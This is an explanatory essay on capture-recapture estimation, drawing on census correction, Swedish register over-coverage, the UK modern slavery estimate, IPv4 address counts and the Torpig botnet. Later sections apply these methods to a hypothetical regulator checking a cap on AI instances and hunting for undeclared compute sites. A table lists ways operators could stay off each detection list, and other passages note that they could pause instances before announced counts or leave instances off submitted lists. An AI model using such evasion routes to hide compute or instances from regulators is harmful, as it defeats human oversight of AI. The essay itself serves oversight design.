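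Congress and the states use census figures for many other purposes, such as drawing electoral districts and distributing money. According to the *Technical Summary of A.C.E. Revision II*, the Bureau still expected to correct the figures for all these purposes if the survey improved them.

Supporters of correction argued mainly from fairness between groups. The revised survey showed a net overcount of 1.13% for non-Hispanic White residents and a net undercount of 1.84% for Black residents. Publishing the uncorrected count leaves that gap of about three percentage points in every decision that uses it, so refusing to correct also benefits some groups and harms others. Supporters could also cite the Bureau's own comparison of the likely errors in the census and the revised estimates for counties and towns. The revised estimates did better on every measure except the population totals of places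 with at least 100,000 people.

Opponents doubted that anyone could correct the count reliably, and the Bureau itself decided against a correction three times. The first time, it had to deliver figures for electoral districts by 1 April 2001. The survey then indicated a shortfall of 1.2%, while demographic analysis indicated a surplus of 0.7%. *Summary of Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation for Census 2000*, a Census Bureau paper with a title similar to Mulry's, says that nobody could explain the discrepancy by the deadline. The Bureau decided against a correction again in October 2001, after a first correction for duplicates had cut the shortfall to 0.06%.

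The third refusal, in 2003, concerned the much improved final estimates. The Bureau had three technical objections:

- Children under ten showed a net overcount of 0.46% in the survey but a net undercount of 2.56% in demographic analysis, the more reliable method for young children.
- The survey estimated overcounts of more than 10% in 107 of the country's 19,269 towns and cities. Most of these places had fewer than 100 residents, and the Bureau could neither confirm nor explain the figures.
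- The Bureau had added men whom both counts had probably missed, using the ratio of men to women in demographic analysis. The addition was as high as 10% for Black men aged 30 to 49. For all other men, the data supported only one shared rate per age group, although the true rates surely differed between, say, Hispanic and White men.

The first refusal looks right in hindsight, because a correction would have added 3.3 million people to a count that was probably already too high. The 2003 decision is harder to judge. The analysis supporting the revised estimates left out several errors that could not be measured, including those behind two of the three objections. But the uncorrected census that the Bureau kept also had known errors. The survey showed where the census had gone wrong, but it may not have been accurate enough to replace the counts for individual towns.

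### People who left Sweden without telling anyone

Sweden keeps a continuous population register, so it doesn't need to send out a form to learn who lives there. Anyone with a legal right to stay who plans to live in the country for at least a year must register with the tax authority, which issues a personal identification number. Without this number it is hard to open a bank account or get a mobile phone, so new arrivals have good reason to register. Emigrants must also report their departure, but they gain little by doing so, and many don't.

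The register therefore contains erroneous inclusions, which demographers call over-coverage. Over-coverage is the share of entries that belong to people who have left or died without the register recording it:

over-coverage = 1 − (estimated population ÷ number on the register)

Over-coverage is a percentage of the register, whereas net coverage error is a percentage of the true population. If nobody is missing from the register, over-coverage of 12.5% equals a net coverage error of +14.3%. Sweden records births and deaths well, so people who have left but remain on the register make migrants' birth and death rates look lower than they are.

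A simple remedy is to look for signs of life, such as earnings records for employees or enrolment records for students. Statisticians can treat everyone with at least one such record in a year as present and everyone else as gone. But this rule also removes people who still live in the country but have no such records, such as a homemaker with no income of her own or a pensioner whose money comes from abroad.

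*Using population register data and capture-recapture models to estimate over-coverage in Sweden* (Santos, Mussino and colleagues, 2024) replaced the rule with a probability. Capture–recapture began with biologists who caught animals, marked them, released them and noted which ones they caught again. In Sweden, each administrative record serves as a trap, and the identification number is the mark. The two-list method needs a closed population, but an open-population model lets people enter, leave and return, and estimates how often they do. A person's presence in Sweden in a given year is a hidden state, which the statistician infers from that person's records over many years.

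An invented example shows how to calculate the probability that a registered migrant with no records in the past year is still in Sweden. Suppose 1,000 registered migrants were all in Sweden a year ago. Since then, 10% have moved abroad, and half of those reported the move and came off the register. One in ten of the people in Sweden has no record for the year, and people abroad never have any. This means 90 of the 900 migrants still in Sweden have no record, as do the 50 who are abroad but still on the register. A registered migrant with no record is therefore still in Sweden with a probability of 90 ÷ 140, or 64%.

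If a person leaves no record for a second year, the probability that they are in Sweden drops to about 14%, because by then most of the residents who had no record in the first year have left one and most of the emigrants have not. If a record does appear in the second year, the probability that the person was in Sweden during the first year rises to 97%. The sign-of-life rule would have classified all 140 people as gone after the first year.

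The real results follow this pattern. Santos and colleagues studied adults who had first moved to Sweden between 2003 and 2015. If migrants left no record for one year and then reappeared, the estimated probability that they had been in Sweden that year was mostly above 50%, and above 75% if they had arrived only a year earlier. After two years without a record it was mostly below 25%, and after three or four it was very low. Over-coverage in their model peaked around 2009–2010. It depended most on how many emigrants failed to report their departure, and people from Eastern Europe, the Middle East and North Africa failed to do so more often than people from Western Europe.

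### Records of people who are not there

In the 2024 model, any record counts as proof of presence, but Sweden's family income register isn't reliable proof. It lists a person if anyone in the household has an income, so a man who has moved to Spain can stay on it for years because his wife works in Malmö.

*A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference of population size* (Brown, Matechou and colleagues, 2026) allows for such false sightings. In a hidden Markov model, each person moves between unseen states with probabilities that depend on their current state, and each state produces records with its own probabilities. This model has eight states. Four can last for years: present in Sweden, abroad after reporting the departure, abroad without reporting it, and dead. The other four last a single year and keep events such as a recorded return in the right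 order. In the model, a person abroad can still appear in the family income register, but in none of the other nine.

If the only record of a man in one year was family income, the model gives a 61% probability that he was in Sweden. For a woman the probability is 70%, probably because more women live on a partner's earnings. By the third consecutive year of such records, the probability is close to zero for both.

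| Year | Over-coverage in the 2026 model |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 6.6% |
| 2009 | 12.5% |
| 2012 | 11.0% |
| 2015 | 8.8% |
| 2016 | 11.3% |

These estimates follow the same course as those of Santos and colleagues until 2015 but are higher throughout. When Brown and colleagues removed the false sightings from their model, estimated over-coverage fell by 3–4% (apparently percentage points), which would put the 2009 peak near 9%. The published 95% confidence interval for that year is only 12.3% to 12.6%, so again one assumption about what a record means affects the estimate far more than sampling error does.

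The rise in 2016 may be partly due to the study's design. In each earlier year, new arrivals lowered the share of phantom entries, because the model treats all arrivals as present in their first year. The study includes no arrivals from 2016.

The new method can also use the data on all 721,854 people, whereas the earlier one was so slow that Santos and colleagues had to use a 5% sample. The two models agree on most influences, but women are more likely than men to report their departure in the 2024 results and slightly less likely in the 2026 results.

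The model is weakest for people who move often. It allows one move per person per year, because most of the registers are annual. Its estimate of over-coverage in 2009 was 39% among migrants from Denmark and Norway and 8% among those from the Middle East and North Africa. Many Danes and Norwegians do leave without reporting it, but some cross the border for work several times a year, and the model has to place them in one country or the other.

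### Copies that share every trait

The US Census Bureau could find duplicates because two people seldom share a name and all their other details. Among instances run from one file, matching by traits would count a million legitimate copies as one mind with 999,999 duplicates. Matching by differences that arise later, such as the contents of memory, could count one instance as two if it was listed at nine o'clock and again at ten, because its memory could have changed in between.

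Matching instances therefore requires identifiers that someone issues, as the Swedish tax authority does. The Swedish number works because residents need it every week, for things like banking. Instances have no such need, so the law would have to create one, for example by requiring chips that cannot start an instance without a number from the regulator. Swedish residents also have more reason to report arriving than leaving, whereas an operator near its cap would be quick to report that an instance had stopped and slow to report that one had started.

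Capture–recapture assumes that a marked animal remains one animal, but an operator can copy a numbered instance while it is running. Both copies then carry the same number and history until someone gives one of them a new number. An instance also has to keep its number when it is paused or moved to another data centre. If the number changed at every restart, one machine's work would look like many instances. Death is permanent in the Swedish model, but an operator who has kept a stored file can restart an instance it reported as deleted.

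Some records would also falsely suggest that a digital mind is running. An AI companion's account can keep sending birthday greetings and monthly bills when no instance of the companion is running. Those records show only that a customer exists, much as the family income register shows only that somebody in the household has a job.

### An instant or a day

The Swedish model can use yearly steps because most people move less often than that. If instances run for an hour on average, as in the earlier example, and each is replaced when it stops, a list of every instance that ran during a day would be many times longer than a list of those running at noon.

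A regulator could count instances at a stated instant, or add up instance-hours, where one instance-hour is one instance running for one hour. The invented register has a cap of 20 million. In the first column of the table, the operators run 20 million instances around the clock. In the second, they run 25 million for eight hours during the day and 17.5 million for the other sixteen.

| | Steady | Busy by day |
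|---|---|---|
| Running at 03:00 | 20 million | 17.5 million |
| Running at 15:00 | 20 million | 25 million |
| Instance-hours in 24 hours | 480 million | 480 million |
| Average number running | 20 million | 20 million |
| Different instances in 24 hours, from midnight | 500 million | 497.5 million |

The last row is the number running at midnight plus the 480 million that start during the day. That total is about 25 times the cap, although the steady operators never exceed the cap. It depends heavily on how long instances last. If they ran for ten minutes on average instead of an hour, the steady operators would start 2.88 billion a day and use the same number of instance-hours.

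Whether the busy operators break the law depends on how legislators write the cap. If it limits the number of instances running at once, they exceed it by a quarter for eight hours every day. If it limits instance-hours to 480 million a day, they comply. Someone worried about how many digital minds exist at once would prefer the first rule, and someone worried about the total amount of experience, if there is any, would prefer the second.

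The inspector also needs different evidence for each rule. To check a limit on the number running at once, she needs a count at a moment the operators can't predict, because they could pause the extra 5 million instances a few seconds before an announced count. A single random count would fall in the busy period one time in three. To check a limit on instance-hours, she needs the start and stop times of every instance, including those that ran for ten seconds in the middle of the night.

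## Estimating people no list covers: modern slavery in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, "modern slavery" covers forced labour, servitude and human trafficking. Many victims live under someone's control, and some do not realise that their treatment is a crime, so a household survey would miss most of them. An inspector looking for undeclared data centres has a similar problem, because people who hide a data centre will not report it on a form.

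However, police forces, charities and other bodies each come across some victims, and the same person sometimes appears on more than one of their lists. Multiple systems estimation applies capture–recapture to three or more such lists, using the overlaps to estimate how many people are on none of them. Unlike the two-list method, it can allow for some list dependence, where being on one list changes a person's chance of being on another.

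The best-known example is an estimate that Silverman (2014) made in *Modern Slavery* as chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. He started from 2,744 potential victims recorded in 2013, not all of whom the authorities had confirmed, and estimated that there were between 10,000 and 13,000 in all. The figure became part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act of 2015.

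### Five lists and an empty cell

The National Crime Agency had gathered the cases from its own intelligence, the national referral system for trafficking victims, and the replies of 37 police forces and four charities. Silverman sorted them into five lists by who had reported them. The police list, which includes the Agency's own cases, had 1,169 people. The list from government bodies such as the Border Force had 807, the charity list 567, the general public list 336 and the local authority list 94. Of the 2,744 people, 2,523 were on one list only, 214 were on two, and seven were on three or four.

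A person can appear on any of 32 combinations of the five lists, from all five to none. The records give a count for 31 of these, though many of the counts are zero. The method has to estimate the remaining count, the number of people on no list (the empty cell).

A log-linear model predicts how many people are on exactly a given combination of lists by multiplying a base number by one factor for each list in the combination. In Silverman's model the base is 8,569 and the factor for the police is 0.117, so the model predicts about 1,000 people on the police list alone. The recorded number was 995. If the lists were independent, these factors would be enough. The factor for local authorities is 0.0062, so these factors alone predict about six people on the police and local authority lists and no others, but there were 19.

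The model deals with such gaps through interaction terms, which are extra factors for pairs of lists. A factor above 1 means that being on one list raises a person's odds of being on the other, and a factor below 1 means that it lowers them. For the police and local authorities the factor is 2.5. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum, hence the model's name:

log *m* = μ + α₁ + α₂ + β₁₂

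Here *m* is the expected number of people on lists 1 and 2 only, μ is the logarithm of the base, each α belongs to one list, and β is the interaction. For this pair the sum is 9.056 − 2.149 − 5.088 + 0.922 = 2.741, so *m* is 15.5.

| On exactly these lists | Recorded | Predicted without interaction | Interaction factor | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 995 | 1,000 | none | 1,000 |
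| Police and government | 76 | 80 | none | 80 |
| Police and local authorities | 19 | 6 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Charities and local authorities | 15 | 3 | 4.6 | 13 |
| Charities and the public | 1 | 17 | 0.05 | 1 |
| No list | unknown | 8,569 | none | 8,569 |

Silverman added interactions between pairs of lists one at a time until the improvement in fit no longer justified a more complicated model, and ended with six of the ten possible pairs. He suggested a reason for each. Local authorities refer children to charities and the police, which makes those overlaps large. Tips from the public often lack the details needed to match them to a known case, and some charities are reluctant to share names with the government, which makes those overlaps small.

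None of the factors applies to people on no list, so the base alone gives their estimated number, 8,569. Adding the 2,744 recorded victims brings the estimated total to 11,313, with a 95% confidence interval from 9,918 to 13,046. Leaving out the public's list, where matching was least certain, hardly changed the result.

### An assumption nobody can test

A model with every possible interaction among the five lists has 32 terms. There are only 31 counts to fit it to, so a statistician has to fix at least one term by assumption. The usual assumption is that there is no interaction among all five lists at once. Silverman also assumed that there was none among any three or four.

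With three lists, the usual assumption leads to a short formula. If *n*₁₁₀ is the number of people on the first and second lists but not the third, and so on, then

*n*₀₀₀ = *n*₁₁₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁ ÷ (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁)

The formula allows any pair of lists to be dependent. It assumes that the dependence between the first two lists is equally strong among people who are on the third list and people who are not. Measuring that dependence takes four counts in each group. All four are known for people on the third list, but for the others, one is the unknown number of people on no list, so no one can check the assumption.

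Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, showed that when the assumption is wrong, the estimated number of hidden people in large samples is e^γ times the true number, where γ is the true interaction among all the lists and zero means none. If γ were −0.7, the estimate would be about half the true number. The recorded counts could be the same for any value of γ, so a good fit to those counts is no evidence about the number of hidden people.

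Differences in how easy people are to find are enough to make γ differ from zero. In the earlier example of a town where 200 of the 1,000 residents were hard to find, the two-list estimate was 25 too low. Adding a third list with the same chances of finding each group, and using the formula above, gives about 1,012, which is 12 too high. Binette and Steorts prove that such differences can only lower the estimate with two lists, but can lower or raise it with three or more. In the cases they calculated, adding a third list reduced the error considerably, but going from three lists to six made almost no difference.

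### The dispute over the British figure

By 2018 the Home Office was calling its figure the most robust estimate to date. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that the method was unsuitable for counting victims of modern slavery. They objected mainly to the way the model was chosen and to the interactions it left out.

Silverman had used the data to choose six interactions, then calculated his confidence interval as if he had known in advance that those six were the right ones. To measure the effect, Whitehead and colleagues fitted a model with all ten interactions, treated it as the truth, and generated 10,000 artificial data sets from it. The true hidden number was 8,432. Silverman's procedure gave an average estimate of 12,193, and its 95% intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. Fitting all ten interactions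 to each data set gave much wider intervals, which contained the true number 94.4% of the time.

The second objection concerns interactions among three lists. Silverman started with no interactions in his model and added them. The critics used an equally standard procedure, starting with every interaction between two or three lists and removing terms one by one. Their final model included two three-list interactions, and their estimate of the number of victims was half of Silverman's.

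| Model for the 2013 data | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs, built up | 11,313 | 9,918 to 13,046 |
| Built up, with the interval corrected for model choice | about the same | 9,300 to 14,300 |
| All ten pairs | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Nine pairs and two triples, cut down | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |
| All ten pairs and all ten triples | 3,392 | 2,751 to 64,373 |

The last model worked only after the critics replaced some of the zeros in the data with 0.1, so its estimate of 3,392 deserves little weight. Its wide interval is more informative, because it shows how little the data constrain the estimate once a statistician allows that triples might matter.

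Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. The critics' rejoinder, *Whitehead et al. Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), reports that the defenders argued that the method is widely accepted and that richer countries had no reliable alternative before it. It also reports their arguments that a fair simulation would have left out the four interactions Silverman had found insignificant, and that the objection to choosing a model from the data would disqualify all statistical modelling.

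The point about the simulation is partly valid, because the 39.1% comes from a single assumed truth. But when supporters of the method ran their own test, uncorrected intervals contained the truth 61.4% of the time. They also developed the correction in the second row of the table, which repeats the choice of model on many resampled versions of the data. In one example, it raised that figure to 90%. The first objection was therefore right, but statisticians can largely correct the fault it identified.

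The second criticism is more serious. Whitehead and colleagues compared the models on two standard scores that weigh fit against complexity. Silverman's model did better on one and theirs did better on the other. They also complained that nobody had explained in plain language what it means for three lists to have no interaction, which makes it hard for a police officer or a charity worker to judge whether the assumption is reasonable. Silverman conceded in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers, and that other ways of fitting may select one of them.

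A similar problem had appeared in the Netherlands. Whitehead and colleagues point to two estimates of the number of potential victims there in 2014, 17,812 and 7,840. Overlapping teams produced them using the same general method, yet the confidence intervals are thousands apart.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) recommended in March 2020 against repeating the exercise, citing changes in the data sources and problems with the statistical model. Silverman (2020), in *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK*, agreed that a repeat would probably not give a meaningful comparison. He had always regarded the figure as tentative and probably too low, and he thought the Act had changed how victims come to appear in the records.

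The critics suggested following the number of recorded victims instead. Referrals to the national system rose from 710 in 2010 to 6,985 in 2018, but the ONS warns that this may only show that the authorities had become better at recognising victims. According to a review described in Policing Insight, the method they had criticised would become possible again if officials kept repeat referrals of the same person as separate entries instead of merging them.

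### Tests against known totals

Nobody knows the true number of victims, so Binette and Steorts tested the method on smaller totals that are known. They treated one list, such as the 94 people known to British local authorities, as the whole population. Forty of the 94 were also on at least one other list, and three of those were on more than one other list. They then tried to estimate the total of 94 from the overlaps among the 40.

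They built eleven such tests from British, Dutch and Australian data and tried four methods. Excluding one Dutch list that had no overlaps, the average estimates were 16% to 41% too low. The 95% intervals contained the true number 60% to 90% of the time, and a refined version of Silverman's approach did best on both measures. A simple model that assumed the lists were independent did about as well as the others.

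Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, which seems generous for a small set of tests. They also caution that everyone in the test populations was on a list, which means the tests left out the people who are hardest to find.

The British estimate was also sensitive to small changes. The refined version of Silverman's method uses a threshold to decide which interactions to include. At the threshold its developers used, the interval was about 10,000 to 15,000, but at a very slightly lower one it was 10,000 to 30,000. Adding or removing a few recorded cases had a similar effect. Binette and Steorts therefore recommend publishing results for a range of reasonable settings.

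### When the overlap is small

Even with independent lists and perfect matching, a small overlap between the lists biases the estimate upwards. The two-list formula divides by the number of matches, so a chance shortage of matches raises the estimate more than an equal surplus lowers it.

Suppose two lists each name 20 of 100 undeclared sites, so that four matches are expected. If there are only two, the estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 2 = 200. If there are six, it is 67. The average of the two is 133. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed adding 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracting 1 from the result:

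*N* = (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of matches. The two estimates become 146 and 62, and their average is 104.

Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2023) tested this by simulation in *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation*. For a population of 100 and two lists that covered 35% and 30% of it, the uncorrected estimate averaged 106.0 and Chapman's averaged 100.4. When each list covered only 15%, the averages were 146.2 and 92.3, so the correction reduces the bias but does not remove it when very few people appear on both lists. In a population of 10,000, the bias was below 0.2% with or without the correction. Zult and colleagues also extended the correction to three or more lists, and found that it substantially changed an estimate of homelessness in the Netherlands. The correction has no effect on errors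 from dependence between lists, which remain however long the lists are.

### A lower bound for undeclared sites

An inspector may have to settle for a minimum. The statistician Anne Chao derived one that needs only the number of sites seen once, *f*₁, and the number seen twice, *f*₂. With *t* lists and *n* different sites seen in all, the bound is

*n* + ((*t* − 1) ÷ *t*) × *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

If every site has the same chance of appearing on each list, the second part equals the expected number of unseen sites. If some sites are harder to find than others, the true number is larger, because many of the least visible sites go unseen and very few are seen twice.

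Suppose an inspector has three lists of suspected computing sites that their operators have not declared. After matching the lists, she finds 60 sites on only one list, 15 on two and 5 on all three, or 80 in all. The bound is 80 + (2 ÷ 3) × 3,600 ÷ 30 = 160, so at least about 80 sites are missing from her lists. Because the counts are small, a standard 95% interval for the bound is wide, running from about 120 to 245.

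The log-linear formula gives a much higher estimate for the same sites. If the 60 and the 15 are spread evenly over the lists, 20 sites are on each list alone and 5 are on each pair. The formula then gives 5 × 20³ ÷ 5³ = 320 unseen sites, for a total of 400. If only one site, instead of five, had been on all three lists, it would have given 64 unseen sites. Chao's bound depends less on a handful of sites because it gives only a minimum, not an estimate of how far the true number exceeds it.

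The bound is supposed to be a minimum, but it can also be too high. It fails if being on one list makes a site less likely to be on another, or if some lists are much longer than others, because both reduce the number of sites seen twice. The British slavery data have both features. Four of Silverman's six interactions are negative, and the police list is twelve times as long as the local authorities' list. The formula gives about 14,600 victims, which is above the top of Silverman's interval.

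Errors in the lists also affect the bound. A sales record may name a shell company while a satellite image gives only coordinates, so the inspector may not realise that both refer to the same site. If she failed to match the records for 5 of the 15 sites seen twice, she would count each of those 5 as two sites, and the bound would rise from 160 to about 248. If 20 of the 60 sites seen once were really cold stores or bitcoin mines, removing them would lower the bound from 160 to about 96.

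Sites would be easier to count than instances because nobody can copy or pause a building, so their number would stay nearly constant while the inspector compiled her lists. Estimating the number of instances from the number of sites would be harder. If 80 unseen sites were as large as the facilities in the invented register, they could run 4 million instances, a fifth of the cap. But small sites are easier to hide, so the real number would probably be lower.

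### Operators who avoid every list

No such lists of undeclared sites exist yet, but several sources could supply them.

| Source | How a site gets on the list | How an operator can stay off it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | A manufacturer reports who bought its accelerators | Buy through intermediaries, or second-hand |
| Grid connections | A utility reports a new load of several megawatts | Use private generators, or an old factory's connection |
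| Satellite imagery | An analyst notices large cooling equipment | Build underground or inside an existing plant |
| Whistle-blowers | An employee or contractor reports the site | Employ few people and tell them little |

A careless operator is likely to be on several of these lists, while one determined to hide would take all the precautions in the last column. Absence from one list therefore makes absence from the others more likely. This positive dependence leads to an underestimate of the hidden population.

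The 80 sites show how large the error can be. Suppose there are 40 careless sites, each with a 50% chance of being on any one list, and 1,530 careful ones, each with a 1% chance. On average, the careless sites would account for 15 of the sites seen once, 15 of those seen twice and all 5 seen three times. The careful ones would account for the other 45 seen once and almost none of those seen more than once. The inspector would have the same counts of 60, 15 and 5. The lower bound of 160 would still be correct, but the true total would be 1,570.

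Some precautions would create negative dependence instead. A site with its own generators may escape the utility's list but show up more clearly in a thermal image. Negative dependence can also arise when people avoid a list because of who keeps it. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), describes victims who report to a charity and often go to a church as well, but avoid the state. The charity's list then overlaps too little with the state's and too much with the church's. An engineer who distrusts the regulator might likewise tell only a journalist.

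Co-operation between agencies would also distort the overlaps. If the satellite analyst looks wherever a whistle-blower has pointed, the two lists are not independent. Whitehead and colleagues expected this to happen with slavery if governments repeated the estimate regularly, because agencies would notice the gaps between their lists and start to share cases. They also noted that trafficked people often travel in groups, so finding one means finding all. Similarly, one employee might reveal four buildings that belong to the same company, and an interval that treated them as four separate discoveries would be too narrow.

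The inspector could test the method on the 400 declared facilities, much as Binette and Steorts tested it on known lists. She would set the register aside, look for those facilities in the sales records, grid connections and images, and check whether the overlaps gave an estimate of roughly 400. An estimate far from 400 would be a good reason to distrust the lists. Even a close estimate would show only that the lists work for operators who have nothing to hide, and she would still have to guess how much worse they work for the others.

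## Counting internet addresses and infected computers

Computer scientists have used overlapping lists to count a digital population, the internet addresses in use. An IP address is the number that tells the network where to deliver data. IPv4, the older and still widespread system, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses. By mid-2014, the registries that hand them out had less than 4% left. Many organisations had received far more addresses than they needed, and nobody knew how many were in use. The number mattered to people who traded addresses or had to decide when to move to IPv6, its much larger successor.

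The obvious method is to ping every address, which means sending it a short message and waiting for a reply. This misses many devices because firewalls often block such messages. *Lost in Space* (Dainotti, Benson and colleagues, 2014) describes an early test on a university campus in which watching the traffic revealed 28% more addresses than probing did. Each method also found addresses that the others missed.

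### Addresses that no list contains

Zander, Andrew and Armitage (2014), in *Capturing Ghosts*, combined ping scans, network traces and server logs to estimate that 1.2 billion IPv4 addresses were in use, about 45% of those reachable from the public internet. Those sources contained only about 750 million addresses. They repeated the estimate with more data in *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation* (2017), using nine address lists from July 2013 to December 2014. The table shows eight of them. The ninth, from the gaming platform Steam, was also large, but its size is confidential.

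| List | How an address gets on it | Addresses, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Ping scan | A device answers a ping | 541.5 |
| Netflix | A customer connects to the service | 202.6 |
| IPv6 test | A web user's browser takes part in a test | 150.4 |
| Web-server scan | A device accepts a connection of the kind websites use | 124.2 |
| Swinburne University | Traffic from the address passes through the university's router | 73.9 |
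| Measurement Lab | A user tests an internet connection | 27.0 |
| Spam list | A mail filter records a likely sender of spam | 19.2 |
| Wikipedia | An unregistered user edits a page | 8.8 |

The nine lists together contained 842 million different addresses. Servers tend to answer pings, while home computers tend to appear in the logs of Netflix or Steam, so lists of the same kind overlap more than independent lists would. Zander and colleagues allowed for this with a log-linear model like the one behind the British slavery estimate. They estimated that 1,167 million addresses were in use, so more than a quarter of them had appeared on no list.

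The slavery estimate had very few people on more than one list. Here the lists were so long that chance hardly mattered, which made it hard to choose a model, because the usual scores for comparing models would have treated every tiny departure from independence as real and accepted far too many interactions. *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture* (2013), an earlier paper by the same group and a colleague, divided most of its counts by 1,000 before comparing models. It acknowledged that this was a rule of thumb and warned that its confidence intervals were not true ones, because the lists were not random samples.

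For the 2017 estimate, they instead left out one list at a time and measured how much the result changed. The standard deviation of the nine results was about 110 million addresses, or 45 million among only the results that included the ping scan. A model with seven hidden classes of address, each with its own chances of appearing on each list, gave 1,239 million. The agreement between the two models is some reassurance about the choice of model, but both used the same nine lists. Neither covers an address that could not have appeared on any of those lists, such as that of an office printer that sits behind a firewall and never contacts the outside world.

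The researchers tested the method on seven networks whose actual usage they knew, ranging in size from about 4,000 to about 131,000 addresses. The estimates were close to the known figures, up to ten times closer than the number of addresses observed or the number that answered pings. For most of the networks, the known figure was the number of addresses in use at the busiest time, whereas the estimate covered every address used in a year. The estimates were closest for the two networks where both figures measured the same thing.

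*Beyond Counting* (Richter, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2016) provided better evidence by using the logs of a large content delivery network, a company that stores copies of web pages on servers around the world to deliver them faster. The company could observe most of the population directly, and its servers recorded 1.2 billion different IPv4 addresses in 2015. This count can fairly be compared with the earlier estimate because growth had stopped in 2014. The true total was probably somewhat higher, because such logs contain few servers and routers. In October 2015, about 8% of the addresses found in either the logs or a set of ping scans appeared only in the scans. Zander and colleagues also expected their own estimate to be somewhat low.

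All these totals count an address as used if it was active at any time during the study. The delivery network recorded 1.2 billion addresses in the year but only 655 million on an average day. Many internet providers keep a pool of addresses and change which one a customer has from time to time. Zander and colleagues cite a study of one provider in which 15% of the addresses were in use at any given time and 75% at some point during the study. They count the whole pool as used, since nobody else can have those addresses. That is reasonable for estimating how many addresses remain, but it doesn't give the number of devices.

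Internet addresses are well suited to capture–recapture. Each is unique and keeps its number, so matching two lists is trivial. The researchers also did not need to consider who was using an address or whether the user had changed.

### Matching lists without showing them

Netflix contributed its customers' addresses to the 2017 estimate without revealing them. The method uses a kind of encryption that gives the same result whatever order the keys are applied in. Each participant encrypts and shuffles its own list, then passes it on for the others to encrypt and shuffle. Once everyone has encrypted every list, an address that was on two lists appears as the same code on both. The participants can count the shared codes but can't turn them back into addresses.

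Anthropic's Sam McCandlish raised the objection, about METR's review, that checks on an AI company may reveal too much to its rivals. This method could partly answer that objection. A chip seller, an electricity utility and a cloud company could count the customers they had in common without showing each other any names. Two operators could check whether the same instance number appeared in both of their records. The prototype encrypted about 3,600 addresses a second on one processor core, so encrypting 20 million instance numbers would take each participant about an hour and a half per list.

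However, Zander and colleagues assume that participants follow the procedure. An operator could hide instances by leaving them off its list before the list is encrypted. A dishonest participant could also submit a list of invented addresses with a few real ones mixed in, to learn whether another list contained the real ones. The researchers' remedy is to encrypt the set of all valid addresses and reject any list with too many addresses outside that set. A regulator could do the same only if it issued instance numbers from a fairly small range, since encrypting every possible number in a large range would take too long.

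### Telling infected computers apart

A botnet is a group of computers that criminals control through malicious software. In early 2009, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took control of one called Torpig for ten days, so that the infected machines reported to their server. The researchers counted 1,247,642 IP addresses in those reports but estimated that the reports came from only 182,800 machines (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009, *Your Botnet is My Botnet*).

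The researchers could make this comparison because each report contained an identifier, which the software usually calculated from the model and serial number of the computer's hard disk. They received 180,835 different identifiers. To check whether each belonged to a single machine, they looked at four other details in the reports: the operating system, the regional settings, and the build and version of the malicious software. These should have stayed the same for any one machine, but the researchers found 2,079 conflicts, which suggested that some machines shared an identifier. Counting each combination of the identifier and these four details as a separate machine gave a total of 182,914.

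Some of those machines belonged to other researchers who were studying the software. The team removed 40 that had the identifiers of standard virtual machines, which are computers simulated inside a real one. It removed another 74 that sent requests the genuine software could not have produced, which left 182,800 machines. Identifying machines by five details instead of one changed the total by about 1%, while counting addresses would have made it almost seven times too high.

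Hardware identifiers may fail to distinguish digital minds that run on virtual machines. By default, all copies of a virtual machine have simulated disks with the same serial number, so they produce the same identifier.

The address count was too high because internet providers kept giving the same machines new addresses. One machine changed its address 694 times in ten days. Since infected machines reported every twenty minutes, or about 720 times in ten days, this one had a new address for almost every report. Another 705 machines used more than a hundred addresses each. Providers' practices differed so much that the address count ranked the countries in the wrong order.

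| Country | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.7 |

Germany had twice as many addresses as the United States but fewer than half as many infected machines.

Shared addresses, by contrast, lower a count. A home or office router usually gives all the devices behind it one public address, and 78.9% of the infected machines were behind a router, firewall or similar gateway. Stone-Gross and colleagues found 9,336 machines that shared 2,753 addresses, so counting addresses would have missed more than two-thirds of that group. The total was still far too high because address changes added more to the count than sharing removed.

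The error also depended on how long the researchers counted. Within an hour, there were only 1.3% fewer machines than addresses, because few machines changed address between reports. Over a day, the gap was 36.5%. Even so, the average number of addresses per day, 179,866, was close to the total number of machines over ten days. Stone-Gross and colleagues call the daily average a reasonable approximation of that total, but the agreement looks like luck, with two errors cancelling out: a day's addresses include some machines several times and omit those that were switched off.

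### Model servers that anyone can reach

Researchers have more recently counted AI software from outside. Ollama is a program for running language models on your own computer, and some owners leave it open to requests from anyone on the internet. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, searched for such servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and found them at 152,137 different addresses. Their roughly 4.8 million daily sightings over 362 days average about 13,300 addresses a day.

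The unit is again the IP address, which might belong to a machine that serves a model to hundreds of people or to one that nobody is using. About 26.4% of the addresses appeared on only one day. Some of these may have been brief experiments, and others permanent servers that later moved to a new address. The count also leaves out every model behind a firewall or a login, which presumably includes the large commercial services.

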